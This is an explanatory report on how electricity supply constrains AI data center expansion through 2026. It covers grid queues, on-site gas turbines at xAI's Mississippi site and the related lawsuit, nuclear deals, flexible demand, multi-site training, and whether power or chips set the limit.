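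At the start of December 2026 these were still proposals open for comment, and they differ by region. Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026) summarizes the argument of two economists, Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who doubt that FERC's approach will work because the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested when it comes to large users. The economists expect developers to keep finding ways around the normal process.

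### Malaysia and Ireland

Malaysia has connected data centers faster than most American utilities have. In 2023 its national utility, Tenaga Nasional, introduced a fast track that it said would cut the time to supply a data center from three or four years to about 12 months. Much of the growth has been in Johor, across the water from Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Tenaga Nasional could promise this speed partly because one company planned and owned peninsular Malaysia's whole transmission network, and because the region had far more generating capacity than it needed at peak demand, so new data centers could use existing plants. If demand keeps growing, the spare capacity will run out and Malaysia will also have to wait for new plants.

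Ireland had much less spare grid capacity. Data centers used 5% of its metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. From 2021 the regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to assess each application on local grid limits and on whether the site could supply its own power. In practice, EirGrid stopped offering new connections around Dublin, and it expected this to last until about 2028. The moratorium slowed new projects but did not reduce the load, because sites with existing contracts kept growing.

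In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced this with conditions under which developers can get connections again. Because the grid lacks supply, a new data center has to provide generation or storage equal to its requested demand, on its site or nearby. After a transition period, it also has to match 80% of its annual use with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

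## Getting power without waiting for the grid

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate electricity on the site, build beside an existing power plant, agree to use less when the grid is full, or split the computing among smaller sites. Many combine these approaches. The industry calls power that reaches a site without crossing the public network *behind-the-meter* power, and power that arrives over the network *front-of-the-meter* power. The distinction affects which rules apply and who pays for the wires.

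### Gas turbines and engines

Most on-site generation for AI burns natural gas. A gas turbine works like a jet engine attached to a generator, and a gas engine works like a very large truck engine. The site needs a pipeline, an air permit and spare machines. It needs the spares because, without a grid connection, it can't draw on hundreds of other power plants when its own machines fail. A 300 MW campus with 18 MW turbines would need 17 running at once and a few more in reserve.

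Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that builders could finish a gas plant in under two years. That estimate covers only construction, and new buyers of the largest turbines now wait four years or more before they can install one. Smaller, trailer-mounted turbines can be running within months, but they burn more gas per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI also estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, plus 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to run. At that price, a gigawatt of gas capacity would cost about $0.9 billion to build, or 3% of the $30 billion cost of a gigawatt AI data center.

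Halcyon, a firm that tracks energy projects, counted 85 GW of planned US gas plants, with on-site projects a fast-growing part, according to an interview in Volts' *For data centers, a little flexibility*. Few of these plants were running by late 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* noted that Meta's Orion site and xAI's Colossus had both opened with hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power, but Epoch's researchers knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of it. Generating a gigawatt from gas requires a large pipeline, which brings more permits and delays. Most operators therefore treat on-site gas as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready.

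State law can also hinder on-site generation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that compared on-site options in 2024, noted that some states require a company to register as a utility before it can supply its own site. California, for example, regulates anyone who burns fuel to produce more than 100 MW.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to open two large sites near Memphis, Tennessee, before the grid could supply them. It built the first, Colossus 1, in just over four months in 2024. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that 16 months would normally be very fast for such a project.

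xAI's site started with around 14 turbines and grew to as many as 35, which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. By October 2025 the site was using grid power for most of the day and its own generators at peak times.

For the second site, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that they would need no air permit. It considered them mobile because they would stay on trailers, and temporary because each would be there for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP's complaint, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, xAI then installed at least 27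 turbines between August 1 and December 18, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. That much capacity could power a mid-sized city.

The NAACP sued in April 2026, saying that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of smog-forming nitrogen oxides. In May it asked the court to shut them down while the case proceeds. Homes stand half a mile from the plant and an elementary school about a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. This account is partisan, since Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.

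xAI's affiliate had meanwhile obtained a state permit for 41 turbines at Southaven. The NAACP and two local groups appealed against it, as NAACP (2026) announced.

The Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, arguing that it could threaten national security because federal agencies rely on AI tools. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She did not consider the court bound by the state's earlier assurance (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to shut the turbines down.

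The site had grown to 69 turbines by October, while the case was still going on, and xAI had a five-month extension for its temporary turbines because the permanent ones were late, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). If the newer turbines are as big as the first 27, which is a guess, the total is about 1.3 GW, more than any off-grid plan that Epoch's researchers knew of a year earlier. The site may keep some of the newer turbines in reserve.

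The law allows penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a violation lasting a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the total for a year would be about $1.2 billion. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, so even the larger penalty might not have deterred it. A court order to switch the turbines off would cost far more, because the chips would lose most of their power. Other developers can build just as quickly only if they find a regulator as willing as Mississippi's and accept that a court may later disagree.

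### Building beside a reactor

A nuclear plant runs day and night and usually has a wide belt of open land around it, so a data center can sit next door and take power over a short private line. Because the plant already exists, the data center in principle needs only that line, but arguments over who pays for the grid have been the main cause of delay.

In 2024 Talen Energy sold Amazon a data center campus beside its 2.5 GW Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW. The campus could already take 300 MW directly from the plant, and Talen wanted to raise that limit. Two utilities objected, arguing that the private line let Amazon avoid its share of the cost of a grid it still relied on. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the increase in November 2024. It issued a second order in 2025, and the dispute went to a federal appeals court.

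Talen and Amazon got around the dispute in June 2025 by agreeing to drop the private line. Under the new contract, the plant sells its power into the PJM grid, and Talen supplies Amazon as an ordinary retail electricity company would. The arrangement no longer needs FERC's approval, according to Utility Dive. Amazon will get up to 1,920 MW, twice the original amount, through 2042, with deliveries reaching that level by 2032 at the latest. The companies planned to switch the existing 300 MW to grid supply in spring 2026, after an upgrade to the transmission lines.

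Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* gives the contract's total price as $18 billion over 17 years. That would be about $63 per megawatt-hour if Amazon took the full amount of power from the first day. It will take less in the early years, so the real price is higher, perhaps $70 to $80. At $80, a site drawing a full gigawatt all year would pay about $700 million, a little over 2% of what the site cost to build.

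The direct arrangement at Susquehanna reached 300 MW. The expansion became a power purchase agreement with an existing plant, which adds no new supply to the region.

FERC has since tried to write clearer rules. In December 2025 it found that PJM's terms for users located at power plants were too vague and told PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) describes. A data center using these services pays for the amount of grid power it reserves, and it can reserve less if it can limit what it takes. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) reports that FERC accepted some of PJM's proposed terms in June 2026 and sent others back.

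There are also few suitable plants. Epoch AI counted at least 27 American power plants of all types larger than 2.5 GW, but their owners have probably promised much of the output to other customers. Local governments can also refuse. Talen hoped to put a data center near its 1.5 GW Montour gas plant in Pennsylvania, but in February 2026 all three county commissioners voted against rezoning farmland for it, citing electricity bills and the environment. S&P Global reported that Talen still planned to sign a 1 GW data center contract for 2028.

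### Restarting closed reactors

Restarting a reactor does add power to the grid, because the reactor would otherwise stay shut. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor of about 800 MW at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The owner, Constellation, expected to spend $1.6 billion and reopen it in 2028, and later moved the date up to 2027. The restart would cost about $2,000 per kilowatt and take three to four years. A new American reactor has cost several times as much per kilowatt and taken more than a decade.

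Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which its owner aims to reopen in 2029. Neither plant was due to supply power by the end of 2026. Owners usually start to dismantle a reactor once it closes, so only a few, with perhaps 2 GW of capacity in total, are in good enough condition to restart.

### Solar, batteries and fuel cells

Developers can build solar farms about as quickly as gas plants, in under two years, and don't need a turbine or a pipeline. But solar panels average only about a quarter of their rated output, so a site would need about 400 MW of panels to supply 100 MW around the clock. If the panels cover eight hours of the day directly, batteries have to supply the other 16 hours, which takes 1.6 gigawatt-hours.

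At assumed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system would cost $720 million, or about $7 billion for each gigawatt of steady supply. This is several times the price of a gas plant but less than a quarter of the cost of the data center. Land is a harder limit, since a gigawatt of steady supply would need around 100 square kilometers. The site would also need a backup for dark winter weeks.

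Developers have mostly bought solar power through contracts. Meta contracted for the output of a 350 MW solar farm in Missouri and a 300 MW one in Arizona, whose combined output averages perhaps 160 MW. The Institute for Progress considered solar and wind mostly unsuitable for AI sites because the chips are so expensive that owners want to run them all the time. Batteries are more useful for short jobs, such as smoothing sudden swings in a data center's load or powering it for a few hours when the grid has no spare capacity.

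Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it, so they emit very little of the smog-forming pollution at issue in Southaven. This makes air permits easier to get. They still emit carbon dioxide and need a pipeline, and they cost more per kilowatt than turbines. In 2024, the utility American Electric Power agreed to buy up to 1 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, for data centers and other large customers, beginning with 100 MW. Bloom said in 2025 that it could power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days.

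Geothermal power also runs day and night, but its use for data centers started very small. In 2023 Google and Fervo Energy opened a project that supplies 3.5 MW to Google's data centers in Nevada. Fervo planned a 400 MW plant in Utah, with the first 70 MW due in 2026.

### Agreeing to use less at peak times

A site may also get connected sooner by agreeing to cut its demand in the few hours a year when the grid is full, as PJM and the Southwest Power Pool have proposed. When a utility studies a new data center, it normally assumes the site will run at full power during those hours. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that this assumption causes much of the delay, because AI data centers don't have to run at full power then.

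Norris and colleagues (2025) at Duke University estimated how much new load the American grid could take if the new users agreed to cut their power use at times. Epoch AI summarizes the result as 76 GW if new data centers throttle their chips for 22 hours a year. That is about a tenth of the country's peak demand and nearly twice the 40 GW that Epoch AI estimated for all American data centers in 2024.

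The study compared hourly demand in 22 regional grids with the highest demand each had met in the past. It then added a constant new load and assumed that existing plants could serve it whenever total demand stayed below the old peak. In other hours the new users had to cut back. The 22 hours, or 0.25% of the year, are how long a complete shutdown would have to last to lose the same amount of energy. In practice the sites would cut part of their load over more hours, about 85 a year on average.

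The calculation doesn't account for whether the lines and transformers near a given site could carry the new load. It also assumes that plants which now run only at peak times could run much more often, though their owners use the quiet months for maintenance. The 76 GW would also have to cover all new demand, including new factories and electric heating. The figure is best read as a rough upper estimate of how much new demand the existing power plants could support.

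If a gigawatt site costs $30 billion and wears out in three years, its developer loses about $1.1 million for each hour the chips are idle. Twenty-two idle hours a year would cost about $25 million, which is trivial if accepting them gets the site connected a year or two earlier. But the number of hours depends on the contract. A service like the one proposed by the Southwest Power Pool, which would cut users off when the market price rose above a certain level, could idle a site for hundreds or thousands of hours a year.

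Training is easier to interrupt than most computing, and eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that government energy advisers thought operators could also send some user requests to regions with spare power. The advisers concluded that data centers would also need firm power, which is available at all times. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* predicts that on-site generation will win out over flexible demand, and cites Texas sites that combine their own generators with a grid connection.

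Colossus 1 already works this way on a scale of hundreds of megawatts. It switches to its own generators at peak times, which reduces its demand on the grid while xAI's chips keep running. A developer who does this still has to buy the turbines and get permits for them, even though they run for only part of the day.

### Splitting one training run among several sites

A developer who can't get 5 GW in one place may be able to get 500 MW at each of ten sites. User requests are easy to divide among sites, but a training run is harder to divide because all the chips are training the same model.

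The usual way to train one model across several sites is *data parallelism*. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of training data, and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The sites exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, combine them, and update every copy in the same way before starting the next batch. The raw training data can stay where it is, but the sites must exchange roughly one number for each parameter every few seconds.

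In its 2024 report, Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters and 8-bit gradients. The standard method of combining gradients sends them around the ring of sites twice, for a total of 256 trillion bits. A single network switch of the time, which could carry 51.2 trillion bits per second, would need five seconds to send them. Epoch AI expected that more and better switches could make links of 4 to 20 petabits (thousands of trillions of bits) per second possible by 2030. At 4 petabits per second, the exchange takes 0.06 seconds, and even this low end would support a larger run than the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projected for 2030. The signal also takes about 0.11 seconds to travel twice around an 11,000 km loop.

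In October 2025 Epoch AI analyzed a more detailed case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect the sites. The cluster would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and take about 5 seconds to process each batch. With links of 6 petabits per second, the sites could exchange gradients in 0.22 seconds, which would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run.

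The network would cost about $410 million, made up of $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. But the links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

Finding the spare power is the weak part of the example. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could over a year because it runs at times of peak demand, when other customers need its power. Data centers beside such plants would have to cut their use at those times, so the plan also depends on flexible demand. Epoch AI itself thought these particular plants were unlikely to be ready to supply so much power.

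Nobody has publicly reported a training run on this scale across distant sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra and later models across several data centers, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expected developers to expand single sites to about a gigawatt or more before spreading training across several, because each extra site adds failures, permits and engineering work.

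Bandwidth is a much bigger problem for volunteers who pool computers over the ordinary internet. At 60 million bits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending the gradients of the 72-trillion-parameter model once would take about seven months. Methods that send far less data make training over the internet possible, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that volunteer projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

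### What the extra power costs

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. It started from a single H100, which cost about $30,000 and needed 1,700 W at the site, and assumed that the developer would pay for a new gas plant to supply it. It used the cost of a plant that captures 95% of its carbon dioxide, and a price to the developer of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the plant's running cost. The second column of the table applies the same method to a plant without carbon capture.

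| | With carbon capture | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant, per kilowatt | $2,500 | $900 |
| Power plant, per H100 | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Electricity for a training run, per H100 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| Total as a share of the chip's price | 20% | 9% |
| Same share in 2030 | 40% | 17% |

The share doubles by 2030 because chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient. Epoch AI expected a dollar to buy eight times as many FLOP/s by then, while each FLOP/s would need a quarter of the power, so a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as many watts.

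The method is rough in two ways that partly cancel. It assigns the plant's full cost to one set of chips, though a gas plant lasts for decades, and it counts only nine or ten months of electricity, though owners run their chips for several years.

Gas plants have since become much more expensive. In 2025 John Ketchum, the chief executive of the utility NextEra, put the price of a new one at about $2,400 per kilowatt without carbon capture, around three times the 2022 price. With that figure, the second column gives about a third for 2030, close to Epoch AI's 40%. Chip prices have moved roughly as expected. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, Nvidia's newer systems cost about $15,000 per kilowatt of site power, compared with nearly $18,000 for the H100 alone, so a dollar of hardware now draws somewhat more power.

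A power plant costs much less than the data center it supplies. At $2,400 per kilowatt, it would add about 8% to the cost of a site priced at $30 billion per gigawatt. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that gas capacity for a 7.4 GW cluster would cost about $8 billion, and they expected the United States to spend around $230 billion a year on AI hardware.

Epoch AI's estimate that getting the power takes three to five years from the decision to expand is harder to check, because a developer who decided when the report came out in August 2024 would have the power between 2027 and 2029. xAI went much faster at Southaven by using trailer-mounted turbines, but the permanent ones arrived late. A developer who orders the largest turbines now faces a longer wait, since an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA puts some deliveries more than five years away. The estimate was reasonable for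 a developer who ordered early, but it is probably too short for one who starts in late 2026 and needs a large gas plant.

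## Whether power or chips set the limit from 2024 to 2026

A developer needs chips and a building with enough power to run them, and whichever runs short sets the total. With both measured in gigawatts,

*compute installed in a year = min( chips delivered, powered space finished )*

Suppose chip makers deliver 10 GW of chips in a year, while utilities and builders finish 8 GW of powered space. Developers install 8 GW of chips and store the other 2 GW. Power is then the binding constraint, because only more powered space would let developers run more chips. If chip makers instead deliver 8 GW and utilities and builders finish 10 GW, chips are the binding constraint and 2 GW of powered space stands empty.

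If power is the limit, there should be chips in storage, finished buildings without a power connection, or developers paying far more than usual to get electricity early. If chips are the limit, chipmakers will have sold their output well in advance, prices for chips or parts will be rising, and data halls with power will be waiting for deliveries.

Both sets of signs are harder to interpret in practice. A cloud company that expects 8 GW of powered space orders about 8 GW of chips, so a power shortage mostly shrinks its orders and leaves few unused chips. If Microsoft can't power its whole allocation, the chipmaker can also sell some of it to a competitor with powered space, so power can limit Microsoft while chips still limit computing worldwide. When a company says only that demand exceeds its capacity, it is unclear which input it lacks.

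### From packaging to power to memory

In 2023 and 2024 the shortage was mostly of chips, because advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were scarce. Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said in September 2023 that the company was short of packaging capacity rather than of chips, and that catching up would take about a year and a half. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, the South Korean company that led the market, said in May 2024 that it had sold all of that year's output and nearly all of the next year's.

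In December 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had been short of chips that year but was now limited by power. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him as saying, around the start of November 2025, that Microsoft might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was already his problem. He lacked "warm shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains are empty data center buildings that already have power, water and other necessary services.

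Nadella's statement that Microsoft had idle chips is the best-known evidence that power was the limit, and he had no obvious reason to publicize the problem. But he did not say how many chips were idle, so they could have been 1% of Microsoft's stock or 20%. He also described a shortage of finished buildings near power, which could come from a late substation, late construction or both.

Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them with electricity. Each was designed for about 48 MW, so together they equal 0.3% of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for AI worldwide. Both were smaller than the AI campuses that developers now build.

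Amazon went through a similar change and then partly reversed it. In July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said power was the company's biggest constraint, ahead of chips. In October he said that Amazon had added more than 3.8 GW of power capacity in the previous 12 months, and that the industry's bottleneck might at some point move to chips.

By the following summer, parts were a serious problem again. Higher prices for memory and other components raised Amazon's planned spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reports that Jassy named memory as the main reason. If the plan was otherwise unchanged, Amazon was paying 10% more for the same equipment. Buyers pay that much more when sellers can't make enough. Even at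 $220 billion, Jassy expected Amazon to fall short of demand in 2026 and probably in 2027.

SK Hynix said in August 2026 that it expected the memory shortage to last through 2030. The date deserves some suspicion, because customers who expect a long shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices, which benefits a memory maker. The rise in Amazon's costs is better evidence, because Amazon was paying them.

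New powered space was also becoming available. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, quotes Jassy as saying that Amazon installed an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost at once. That is about 2.25 million accelerators a year. If each needed as much site power as an H100, Amazon would be powering another 3.8 GW each year. Amazon's own chips probably need less, but it would still be powering gigawatts of new equipment each year.

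*Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft added 31 data centers in the spring quarter of 2026 and 24 in the summer quarter. Sales growth at Azure, its cloud business, rose from 43% to 48% between those quarters. A year after Nadella's complaint, Microsoft was opening buildings quickly, though not as quickly as it wanted. It had told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capital spending in the summer quarter but spent $45.2 billion. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that some computing capacity from outside suppliers arrived late, but doesn't say whether the suppliers were waiting for power, chips or builders.

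Money had also begun to matter by then. Alphabet and Meta both reported in October 2026 that they had spent more cash than they took in during the summer quarter. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42 billion, though it planned to spend more in 2027. If investors stop accepting this, budgets will set the limit, as they did in the forecasts made before 2024.

### Counting idle chips and late sites

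Nobody has published a count of idle AI chips. The closest figure is Epoch AI's estimate that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, so about 4 million, or 20%, were not.

Rapid growth in sales would leave about four million H100-equivalents idle even without a power shortage. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each quarter's sales are 1.26 times the previous quarter's, and the latest quarter accounts for about 20% of everything sold so far. Four million would therefore be idle if a chip takes about three months to go from sale to use, which is a plausible time for shipping, installation and testing. The 16 million is itself a guess, so these estimates don't rule out a large pile of unpowered chips, but they don't point to one either.

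Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for AI's total power can't show whether power or chips set the limit, because a chip in a warehouse adds as much to that total as a chip in use.

Measurements of delays are just as scarce. OpenAI and its partners had 0.3 GW of Stargate running in April 2026, at Abilene in Texas, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW across its American sites by 2029. Reaching that would mean doubling capacity about every nine months until the end of 2029. In Epoch AI's data, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months, so the plan is ambitious but close to the recent pace, and the small start is not by itself evidence of a delay. Quaglione's *Energy will decide the AI race* reports an International Energy Agency estimate that grid bottlenecks and connection queues put about 20% of planned data center capacity at risk by 2030. That figure is a forecast, and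 "at risk" covers everything from a few months' delay to cancellation.

### Epoch AI against CSIS

In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued in a newsletter called *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power was less of a bottleneck than people believed. CSIS, a Washington think tank that studies security and foreign policy, has taken the opposite position in two papers.

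In CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, Maryam Cope makes the broader claim that power is "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". For decades, she explains, engineers could run smaller transistors at lower voltages, so a chip could do more without using more power. That stopped in the mid-2000s, when lower voltages began to cause leakage and errors. Since then, much of the extra computing has come from running more chips at once, and power use has grown with it. Cope proposes a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which she would measure in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per joule.

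The rule is sensible, but it can't show that power is scarce, because output equals energy multiplied by output per unit of energy whether electricity is scarce or plentiful. One could write an equally correct rule about chips, since output also equals the number of chips multiplied by the output of each chip.

Cope's most direct evidence that power is scarce is a 2024 investor presentation by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. ASML warned that energy use could limit training in the future if the industry did nothing about cost and power. The warning also helped ASML's business, because its machines help chip makers improve efficiency. Cope also describes Aurora, a US government supercomputer with 63,744 GPUs that draws about 39 MW. Aurora shows that large computers need a lot of power, but the American grid has no trouble supplying 39 MW.

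China has plenty of new electricity but a restricted supply of the best chips, which makes it a useful test of the claim. It added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, more than six times the net addition in the United States, according to Financial Times figures that Quaglione cites. If power were the main limit on AI everywhere, China should have been well ahead in computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* instead estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. One site can't represent a country, and Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as Cope herself points out. But the comparison suggests that chips were the limit in China while American companies worried about power.

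CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It calls electricity the most binding constraint on expanding computing capacity in the United States, and judges sites by "speed-to-power", or how soon a data center can get electricity. *Powering AI*, an Atlantic Council brief (Webster and Willey 2026), takes a similar view, as did the Taiwanese technology publication Digitimes in June 2026. The long waits for connections and the expensive ways around them support this narrower claim.

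Epoch AI's case starts with the low cost of energy compared with hardware. Ostrovsky, who restated the case in July 2026, points to how quickly xAI opened Colossus 1 with gas turbines. He also cites the 76 GW that flexible data centers might free up, but concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

Low cost does not guarantee quick supply, since a company can afford a transformer and still wait more than two years for it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that because chips make up 60–70% of the cost of a data center, buyers could pay turbine makers enough above the usual price to make expansion worthwhile. Paying double for a gas plant would add only about 8% to the cost of a site. But a new turbine factory pays off over decades, so turbine makers have to consider demand after the boom, and they remember that orders collapsed in the early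 2000s after an earlier rush to build gas plants.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 GW of firm orders in the supply chain for on-site power by September 2026. That is two and a half times the 30 GW needed by all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The orders are evidence that grid power was short, since buyers wouldn't order so much of their own equipment if the grid could serve them in time. They are also evidence that the shortage could be met, since suppliers wouldn't have signed if they didn't expect to be able to make the equipment. But orders don't show how much of it is running. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, wrote in June that the grid still served most American data centers, and expected on-site power to account for more than half of each year's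 new ones by 2028.

Texas offers some evidence that generation can grow quickly when prices encourage it. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, published in Works in Progress, reports that the state's peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to nearly 30 GW in September 2025. Over roughly the same period, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. Investors had built so much solar that midday power became cheap, but data centers also run at night. The article concludes that the United States isn't short of energy and that the problem is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid. Ostrovsky, who also blames grid connections, would accept much of this argument.

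Much of the disagreement is about what people mean by "power", and over what period. CSIS is right that a grid connection for a particular American site within two years was often the scarcest input in 2025. But the evidence to late 2026 supports Epoch AI's view that enough electricity would be available, from one source or another, to keep AI growing as fast as before. Computing power sold per quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, even though Nadella had been complaining about power since late 2024. Buyers who couldn't plug in chips would eventually have cut their orders, and the sales totals show no sign that they did. Sales might have grown faster still with more electricity, but no one can observe that.

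The supply of chips also responds faster than the supply of power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing capacity shipped doubled. A utility could not double its transmission capacity in three months. A temporary chip shortage can therefore hide a power shortage until chip supply recovers, which is roughly what happened to Microsoft between 2024 and 2025.

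This is why the later 2020s could look different. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports on a study of the growth of AI supercomputers through early 2025, which concluded that builders would probably find the chips and money they needed but might run into power limits by 2030. Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy for the British government, looks further ahead in *AI is going to run out of power*. She starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and notes that the same pace would require 500 GW by 2035, which would use more electricity than all American customers now buy. She concludes that companies have to invest in power now if they want it in the 2030s. Her conclusion doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's view of 2025 and 2026.

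### What a month of delay costs

The argument about cost and speed has a price attached, which is what a developer would pay to get power earlier.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 will need 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. Suppose the hardware loses its value evenly over four years as better chips replace it. Each month then costs the owner

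$22 billion ÷ 48 ≈ $0.46 billion per gigawatt,

whether or not the chips are running. A gigawatt used around the clock for a year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which costs about $0.53 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. One month of delay therefore costs almost as much as a year of electricity.

Newer costs lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a gigawatt site costs $30 billion and chips are 65% of that, in the middle of Dwarkesh Podcast's range. If the chips last four years and everything else lasts 15, the chips lose $0.41 billion in value a month and the rest loses $0.06 billion, for a total of about $0.46 billion (the parts are rounded).

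The true cost depends on whether the developer has already bought the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, or roughly $0.92 billion a month. A company with its chips in storage loses that revenue, less the $0.04 billion a month it saves on electricity. A company that hasn't ordered chips also avoids $0.46 billion a month in lost hardware value, so it gives up about $0.4 billion a month, before staff, upkeep and interest. The $0.46 billion figure is therefore about right for a company that can still postpone its order, but only about half the true cost for one in Nadella's position. SemiAnalysis also says that opening a 400 MW site six months early is worth billions. At its revenue estimate, the site would earn $2–2.4 billion in that time.

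At $0.46 billion a month, a developer can work out how much delay each way of getting power has to save to pay for itself:

| What the developer pays for | Extra cost per GW | Months of delay it must save |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at $120 instead of $60 per MWh, for one year | $0.53 billion | 1 |
| The same, for ten years | $5.3 billion | 11 |
| A gas plant at $2,400 per kW, scrapped once the grid arrives | $2.4 billion | 5 |

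The ten-year figure ignores interest, which would reduce the value of later payments, and the gas plant would need some spare machines. Even so, a developer facing a two-year wait would lose about $11 billion per gigawatt, more than four times the price of the gas plant. Buying the plant would therefore save the developer money even if it scrapped the plant after two years.

That $11 billion is the most a developer should pay, and sellers rarely get it because the developer can look for another site or supplier. In March 2024, Amazon paid about $650 million for Talen's campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant. That is $0.68 billion per gigawatt for the 960 MW in the original contract, which equals the cost of about six weeks of delay. For the 300 MW that Amazon could take directly, it is $2.2 billion per gigawatt, or the cost of almost five months of delay. Chips were still short when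 Amazon made the deal, and a powered site was probably worth less than it was a year later.

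## How compute projections changed when power was included

In 2024, researchers began to include electricity in projections of AI compute, using two methods. Epoch AI estimated how much power a developer could get by 2030, then calculated the largest training run it would allow. Most later researchers assumed that AI would keep growing at its recent pace and calculated how much power that growth would need. The second method can't lower a compute forecast, because it calculates power from the growth already assumed.

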